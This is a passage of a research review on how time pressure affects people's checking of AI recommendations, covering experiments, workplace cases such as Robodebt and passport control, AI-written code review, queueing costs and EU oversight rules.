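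People who asked for advice followed it more than people who saw it automatically, whether the advice was right or wrong. They probably asked when they were unsure, much as Hua and colleagues' participants switched when they had little confidence in their own answer. Showing advice only on request therefore keeps people who feel sure from seeing the AI's errors, but does little to protect those who ask.

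With this design, people under time pressure might ask for advice more often because they have seen too little, or less often because asking takes time. In Boussemart and colleagues' study, participants also had to request the software's plan, and some said they had been under too much pressure to think of using it.

### Making people wait

A delay could encourage people to form their own view without requiring them to record it. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) studied whether waiting helps people judge an algorithm. Park's master's thesis on the same subject, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports experiments with simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm responded slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants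 said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

This pattern is desirable because people became more discerning instead of just more or less trusting. But telling a good algorithm from a bad one is different from catching a good one's occasional mistakes. A passport gate operator works with a single, usually accurate system. If a delay leads the operator to follow the system more, they may also accept more of its rare errors.

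A delay can also change people's impression of the AI without leading them to check its advice. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted slow algorithms less. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) explains that people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they don't treat the extra effort as a sign of quality. With chatbots, a delay can have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), all the answers came from the same model, but participants took slower ones as a sign of deliberation, though with a 20-second delay some began to lose patience or to doubt that the system was working. A message such as "AI is processing the image" might therefore make wrong advice more convincing.

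How much time people lose to a delay depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who would have spent 20 seconds looking at a case loses only 10 seconds to a 30-second wait. In much fast work, though, a 30-second wait would be too long. The longest time limit in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments was 25 seconds, so their participants would have run out of time before the advice appeared.

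Making people pause only on some cases takes less time than making them pause on every case. In *Adjust for Trust*, people had to wait 10 seconds only when their trust in the AI was very high. The AI assistants in that study were right on just 71% or 64% of problems, so very high trust was usually a mistake. With a system right 92% of the time, the same rule would often delay people whose trust was justified.

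### Explaining the advice

An explanation could save time by directing people to the part of a case they need to check. In the logic puzzles, someone who read "low blood pressure" next to a recommended medicine could look for the rule that led to it. But reading the explanation also takes time, and people may not think much about it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names superficial engagement as the cause of the overreliance researchers often find when an AI gives both a recommendation and an explanation. It cites earlier work suggesting that people think more when they get an explanation without a recommendation, since they still have to work out the answer.

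In an experiment with uncrewed vehicles, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether greater transparency (more information about the basis for the advice) could offset time pressure. People caught fewer of the aid's errors with 12 seconds than with 25. Transparency would offset this loss only if it helped more at 12 seconds than at 25. If it helped equally at both limits, it would still be useful, but the gap between them would stay the same.

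Haduong and Smith's study of hotel reviews suggests that some explanations work badly under time pressure. The time limit did the most harm to people reading ChatGPT's explanations, who rejected more correct advice and followed more wrong advice. Other combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of advice, so this result is not evidence against explanations in general. A paragraph of text may be too much to read and check in the time allowed, but the researchers did not test shorter versions of these explanations.

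A numerical score was no better in another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, which had no time limit. The 77 participants saw the AI's answer on every pair and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces, which didn't point them to any particular feature to compare. They asked on 13% of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the AI, and then agreed with it less often. This made them less accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

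### Different help for different people

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, used the same logic puzzles to test whether overreliant people need a different kind of help. All participants worked under the two clocks from the earlier study. To identify overreliant people quickly, the researchers included "probe questions", puzzles with a deliberately wrong recommendation. In the first experiment, they could correctly classify 92% of the 147 participants as more or less overreliant from their responses to two probes. The probes may also have counted towards the classification they were predicting, which would inflate this figure.

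In the second experiment, 526 people saw a random mix of designs until they had answered two probes, which took about six minutes. Some then received a personalised plan. Overreliant people on the plan saw advice from the start when the AI was confident and no advice when it was unsure. The rest of those on the plan saw advice from the start, except on easy puzzles where the AI was confident, which they had to answer before seeing the advice.

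| Group | Accuracy compared with the AI's, personalised | Accuracy compared with the AI's, always AI-first | Seconds per puzzle, personalised | Seconds per puzzle, always AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliant people | +3 points | −3 points | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Other people | +5 points | +9 points | 50.6 | 43.5 |
| Everyone | +4 points | +4 points | 42.2 | 38.1 |

The plan helped overreliant people while barely slowing them down. It slowed the others down more. They were also less accurate, but that could be due to chance. Overall, the plan made no difference to accuracy.

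The gain among overreliant people could have come entirely from hiding wrong advice, so it does not show that they became better at catching errors. The researchers treated the AI as unsure exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the plan hid every wrong recommendation from this group. The AI was wrong on about 20% of puzzles. In the earlier study, hurried people without the AI scored about 0.5 per puzzle. If overreliant people would otherwise have scored zero on the puzzles with wrong advice, hiding it would have raised their overall score by up to 10 points, which is more than the six they gained.

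If an AI's confidence always showed when it was wrong, people would hardly need to check its advice. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right on about half of its low-confidence cases and wrong on 30% of its high-confidence ones. Hiding the low-confidence advice of an AI like that would withhold a lot of good advice and still show many errors to the people most likely to accept them.

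People who were not overreliant accepted 41% of wrong recommendations under the personalised plan, but only 18% when they saw a random mix of designs throughout. In the first experiment, such people saw the random mix for ten minutes before their plan began, and then accepted 22% whichever plan they received. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that these people learn to verify the AI's answers while the designs vary, and that six minutes was too short for the habit to form. The analysis was exploratory, but the idea would be easy to test because people could practise before the time pressure starts.

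Overreliant people reported putting in less effort in both experiments and feeling less pressure in the first. A countdown may therefore have little to do with why some people accept so much wrong advice, and giving them more time may not help much.

Another approach is to have the system learn what help to give. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. For each decision, the system used the person's skill and need for cognition and the AI's confidence to decide whether to show a recommendation, part of an explanation or nothing. People using this system made more accurate decisions than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases they achieved complementary performance, meaning they did better than either people or the AI alone. The school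 doesn't mention a time limit, and people may have been more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's errors, made better use of its good advice or both.

### Comparing the remedies

Unless the table says otherwise, it compares each remedy with showing the advice from the start.

| Remedy | Corrections gained | Correct advice wrongly rejected | Time added | Evidence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
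| Cognitive forcing with meals, Buçinca and colleagues | 27% of AI errors corrected instead of 8% | About 33% instead of 28% | 30 seconds for the wait; no figure for the others | None |
| Answering first in logic puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues | 44% of bad advice accepted instead of 59% | No figure | 14 seconds per puzzle | Yes |
| Judging guilt first, Agudo and colleagues | 43% instead of 34%, possibly by chance | No figure | One extra judgment | None |
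| Advice on request, Kokje and colleagues | Possibly some | Slightly more errors when the AI was right | A key press on 27% of pairs | None |
| Advice only after disagreement, Kokje and colleagues | Fewer: 62% instead of 72% | Less: 4.3% instead of 6.0% | A second decision on 15% of pairs | None |
| Slower advice, Park | People followed bad algorithms somewhat less | People followed good algorithms more | The delay | None |
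| Written explanations, Haduong and Smith | Fewer with a time limit than without | More with a time limit than without | Reading time | Yes |
| Personalised advice, Swaroop and colleagues | Unclear, because the plan hid wrong advice from overreliant people | No figure | 1.5 seconds for overreliant people, 7 for others | Yes, but with no untimed group |

Answering first has the best evidence under time pressure, but in a queue, the extra 14 seconds per case leave less time for other cases. At the speeds in the logic puzzles, a person would finish about 22 puzzles in a 20-minute shift instead of 29. If these were patients who all needed treatment that day, someone would have to treat the other seven faster or let the AI decide alone, and either could lose some of the corrections gained by answering first.

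## From laboratory countdowns to workplaces

Few participants in these experiments did the task for a living, and even the pathologists' estimates affected no patients. Workplaces differ from experiments in several ways that could change how people use a recommendation when time is short.

| | Typical experiment | Typical workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A time limit for each case | A queue or a daily target |
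| AI errors | Often 8% to 50% of cases | Usually much rarer |
| Feedback | None, or during practice | Late, partial or none |
| Cost of a mistake | A small bonus | Harm to someone else, and perhaps a reprimand |
| Skill | Mostly novices | Trained staff |
| Length | Less than an hour | Months or years |
| Checking | Looking again at the screen | Sometimes a phone call, a document or a test |

These differences have mixed effects. Someone with a queue can give a doubtful case more time, which should help with correction. But rare errors probably make correction harder, because a person who has seen hundreds of right answers has little reason to expect a wrong one. Rare errors also make it more reasonable to follow the AI.

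Training helps less than one might hope. Hua and colleagues note that many studies have found that professional experience does not automatically make people better at matching faces, although specialist facial examiners do well. Experienced radiologists resist wrong advice better than beginners, but they are still vulnerable. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing an AI's suggestion, which was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment compared right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether haste would have made either group worse.

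### What employers reward

Experimenters usually pay people for right answers, but employers may reward something else. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), describes two public agencies where staff had the authority to overrule a computer but little encouragement to do so.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers also discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. More time per case would have made little difference in those offices.

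Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared benefit claimants' reported income with tax office data, and a discrepancy could lead to a demand for repayment. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. Their performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy. EDPS attributes the failure to these priorities, since staff had the formal power to override the system. They were in much the same position as participants in the bus experiment who lost points for time but not for errors.

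Both cases are evidence that pressure for volume can accompany poor checking on a large scale. Neither isolates the effect of time pressure, because workload, training, targets and managers' attitudes also made careful checking less likely.

### Long series of cases

People can also speed up when nobody is hurrying them. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected that giving participants too many cases in a row might produce overreliance in experiments. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction above the text. The AI was wrong once in every block of five.

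Overreliance here was the share of people who agreed with the wrong prediction in a block. Among those who did all 50 cases in one sitting, the researchers' fitted line for overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while the fitted time per case fell from about 25 seconds to 11.

Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but so could growing trust in an AI that was right 80% of the time. Nobody worked without the AI, so we also don't know whether people's own judgment got worse over time.

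To test the first explanation, Zhang and colleagues gave other participants the same 50 cases in ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. If long sessions cause overreliance, these people should have shown less of it. Their average did not differ clearly from the single-session average (p = 0.21), and one analysis found them more overreliant. The test may have failed because participants found ten sessions annoying, and each version of the experiment had only about a dozen people. It is therefore still unclear whether long series of trials produce overreliance.

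If people anchor more on AI recommendations when they work through many similar cases in a row, experiments exaggerate the problem for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day. The experiments may describe passport officers and fraud reviewers quite well, since their jobs also involve long series of similar cases.

In a face matching experiment without an AI, students became more inclined to answer "same" over a long series in which mismatches were rare. Fysh and Bindemann had 80 students judge 200 pairs of faces under varying time targets, and only 15 of the pairs showed two different people. Between the first block of 40 pairs and the last, accuracy on different-person pairs fell from 74% to 53%, while accuracy on same-person pairs rose from 66% to 81%. Time pressure does not explain the change, because the targets tightened for half of the students and loosened for the other half.

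Because 37 of every 40 pairs showed the same person, overall accuracy rose from about 67% to 79%. A supervisor who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen steady improvement while the students let more impostors through. An AI that nearly always answers "same person" might strengthen this habit. Breaks may not prevent it, since Fysh and Bindemann cite a study in which performance declined despite regular breaks.

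Over months or years, people may also lose some of the skill they need to correct an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After they began to use AI routinely, the share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may explain the drop. If the doctors did lose skill, they could correct fewer errors even with unlimited time. Workers who learned to hurry may also keep hurrying when they have more time, as participants in the logic puzzles did after the timers were removed.

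### Looking again and finding out more

In most of the experiments, everything a person needed was on the screen, so another five seconds let them compare two noses or reread a student's record. Many decisions at work need information that isn't on the screen. A benefit official who sees two different income figures can't tell which is right by looking at them for longer, and has to ask the claimant or the employer.

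Extra time then helps only if it is enough to finish the check. Suppose a call to an employer takes ten minutes. Raising the time per case from two minutes to five would not affect correction, but raising it to twelve might improve it a lot. The steady gain of about 1 percentage point per second in Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment is a poor guide to this kind of work.

EDPS describes an operator checking a traffic image. Confirming that it shows a person driving takes little time, but judging whether the driver has committed an offence takes longer. A single time limit for both tasks would be too generous for the first and too short for the second.

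### Seconds per case

Reports of how fast people approve a computer's output are fairly common. They show that a review was short, and sometimes that it was too short to be a real check. Showing that speed caused missed errors also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and what the same people would have done with more time.

Passport control illustrates the gap. Hua and colleagues mention reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. That is much longer than the 5 or 6 seconds people usually take to match two faces with no time limit, but the officer also has other tasks to do in that time. The Philippine immigration bureau aims to process 99% of entries and exits at the first inspection within 45 seconds. OpinYon's *seamless processing* explains that this target covers scanning the travel document, typing in data and submitting the traveller's details for a records check.

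The actual time may be shorter than the target. In Inquirer's *BI* (2019), a bureau official says the usual time is 45 seconds, but also that an officer handles 400 to 700 passengers in two or three hours. Even over three hours, 400 passengers would get only 27 seconds each, and 700 would get about 15. These rates are inconsistent with the 45-second figure, though the official may have been speaking loosely.

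Other countries set targets for queuing times. In 2017, Fysh and Bindemann reported that British officers aimed to process 95% of European passengers within 25 minutes of their joining the queue, and Australian officers 92% of passengers within 30 minutes. Both countries often missed their targets. None of these figures shows how many impostors got through, or whether officers using face recognition missed more of them when the queue was long.

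Some reviews are even shorter. According to research that EDPS cites, social media moderators have seconds to judge content that an automated system has flagged. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had found a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Cigna disputed the report. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors were approving the software's output without checking it, though we can't tell from the figure how many denials were wrong.

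In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Its anonymous sources put the system's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military rejected this account and said that analysts examine each target independently. If the sources are right, what the officers checked mattered at least as much as how long they spent, because confirming that a target is a man doesn't show whether the system identified him correctly.

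### Radiology and changes in workload

The best evidence from a workplace would come from a natural experiment in which workload rose and fell for reasons unrelated to how hard the cases were. Researchers would also need the AI's answer on each case, the person's answer, and later evidence of which was right.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) links scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, to the AI's predictions, the radiologists' diagnoses and follow-up imaging. Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of the cases where it found no embolism and 84% of those where it found one. The AI may have been right more often when it found no embolism, so the higher agreement doesn't show that radiologists relied too much on its negative results.

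During the study, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the mean time per scan stayed at 3.6 hours. That time must include waiting, since nobody reads one scan for 3.6 hours, so it could stay the same even if reading time fell by half. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job, so the increase doesn't show that radiologists coped with twice the work.

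The total number of scans rose by only 16%. If the figures cover the same periods, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans each month by the end. Those who remained had more practice with the condition and with the AI, so practice could explain any change in how often they agreed with the AI as easily as haste could.

The researchers plan to use the AI's staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the AI's effect on diagnoses and patients' health. To learn about time pressure, they would also have to test whether the AI's errors led to more missed embolisms in busy periods than in quiet ones.

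In German breast screening, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal", another example of fast approval. Reading time depended on what the images looked like, so it could not be used to test the effect of haste.

### Code written by AI

Software projects keep unusually detailed records of who approved what and when. AI agents now submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that other people can review before merging them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 7,625 were reviewed only by AI agents. People took part in reviewing the other 5,350, or 16% of all the requests.

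The paper acknowledges that a missing record does not prove that nobody looked. A developer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. People may also check the work earlier. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which people often steered the agent and did less independent review of the finished code.

Review seems to be getting more common. In May 2025, 34% of projects that merged requests from AI agents merged all of them without review, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). By February 2026, the share had fallen to 13%. In every month, though, the median request from an agent was merged faster than the median request from a person.

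Other evidence makes it less certain that fast merging means careless review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' requests were merged faster on average, and suggests that these requests may be smaller and more focused. Requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people's requests did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Perhaps developers approve many simple changes with little scrutiny and debate the rest at length.

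Time to merge is a poor measure of time spent checking, because a request can wait a week and then get a one-minute glance. Developers also approve easy changes quickly, so comparing fast and slow approvals might make speed look safe. A better test would compare the faults later found in similar changes, some reviewed at normal times and others when reviewers had more requests than usual for some unrelated reason. None of these four papers reports such a test, so their figures do not show that speed led developers to miss more of the AI's errors.

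### Why rare errors make field tests hard

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether staff correct more errors with longer reviews. It assigns cases at random to shorter or longer reviews and waits until it has 400 AI errors, 200 in each group. If the AI is wrong on 2% of cases, it needs

400 ÷ 0.02 = 20,000 cases

If staff correct about half of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups will extend about 10 percentage points either way, so the organisation could easily miss a real 10-point improvement. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need 400,000 cases for the same precision.

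The interval would be wider if each staff member worked under only one time limit, because some people correct more errors than others. If 20 people each saw 20 errors, and answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 400 answers would carry about as much information as 205 independent ones. Having everyone work under both limits would avoid much of this loss.

Identifying the 400 wrong recommendations is harder than collecting the 20,000 cases. At 45 seconds each, the cases amount to 250 hours of work, which a busy airport gets through quickly. But if an expert needs five minutes to establish the truth about each case, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

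If there are two possible answers, an organisation that checks only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed will find every AI error the person corrected but miss all the ones they didn't, because in those cases the person agreed with the AI. Checking only disagreements would take less work, but it would hide these failures. Ordinary records hide them too. When the software and the officer both accept an impostor, the record shows no sign of a mistake.

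In some fields, the correct answer eventually becomes known. Breast screening programmes count the cancers that appear between screening rounds, and a scan a month later may reveal an embolism. Elsewhere, organisations can plant errors in cases whose correct answers they know. Experts then don't have to search for errors, but some of the problems of laboratory experiments return. If planted errors make up 2% of cases, it takes 20,000 cases to present 400 of them, and staff see about twice as many errors as before. Planting more would take less time but might make staff more suspicious than usual. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, as they probably were in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment.

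### What longer reviews cost

Ten more seconds per case sounds cheap. In a queue it can be expensive, because each person also waits for the longer reviews of everyone in front. Suppose passengers reach a single desk at random, one a minute on average, and review times vary randomly around a mean of s minutes. In the standard model of such a queue (with exponentially distributed review times),

mean time in the system = s / (1 − s)

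This includes both the wait and the review.

| Mean review time | Share of time the officer is busy | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 3 minutes |
| 50 seconds | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 55 seconds | 92% | 11 minutes |

At 60 seconds per passenger, the queue grows without limit. Going from 40 seconds to 50 adds ten minutes to the officer's work each hour, but it delays each of the hour's 60 passengers by three minutes, or three hours in total.

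If the AI is wrong on 2% of cases and ten more seconds raise the correction rate by 10 percentage points, as Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment suggests, the officer corrects 0.12 more errors an hour, or one for every 25 hours of passengers' time. That might be worthwhile if the error would have admitted a dangerous impostor, but not if it would have sent a genuine traveller to a second desk for a minute.

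The delay depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly the same time, going from 40 seconds to 50 would raise the mean time in the system from 1.3 minutes to 2.9. Selective review makes review times vary on purpose. If half of the passengers get 10 seconds and half get 70, the average is still 40 seconds, but the mean time in the system rises from 1.3 minutes to 1.7 because people get stuck behind the long reviews.

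More staff would solve the problem. With two officers serving one queue and 50-second reviews, the mean time in the system would fall to about one minute, though each officer would be idle more than half the time. If an organisation cannot afford more staff, its officers may shorten their reviews when the queue gets long, whatever the official allowance is.

### What oversight rules require

The EU's AI Act addresses the risk of overreliance but sets no minimum time for review. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its text as of 27 July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

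Awareness alone may not help much. Students in Fysh and Bindemann's study followed wrong labels even after a warning to ignore them, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Being able to override a recommendation is also of limited use to someone with 15 seconds per case.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule would not normally apply to a passport gate, because the Act's list of high-risk systems excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. Two reviewers could still make the same mistake if both see the AI's answer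 first and both have a queue.

None of these duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for most high-risk uses, including those in employment and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the one on human oversight was still in development.

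Non-binding guidance goes further. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system gives wrong output to test whether users notice. EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time for the kind of decision they are making, and warns that automation bias can get worse when time is critical.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into practical measures for EU institutions. Under "Time for review", it lists a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. It gives no figures for caseload or review time, and EDPS does not intend it as a test of legal compliance.

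The checklist also suggests measuring how often reviewers override the system, but this rate alone does not show whether they reject the right recommendations. A suggested audit of, for example, 10% of decisions would help. With 20,000 cases and a 2% AI error rate, however, the audit would include only about 40 AI errors, so the correction rate would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

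EDPS also recommends regularly planting errors and periodically testing staff without the system, and these two measures would be more informative together. Suppose reviewers get 20% of the planted cases wrong when they work alone and 50% wrong when the system gives them wrong advice. By the formula for separating skill from influence, the advice overturns (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 38%, of the answers they would otherwise have got right. An organisation could make both measurements in busy and quiet periods to find out whether its staff needed more time to see the evidence or were giving the system too much weight.
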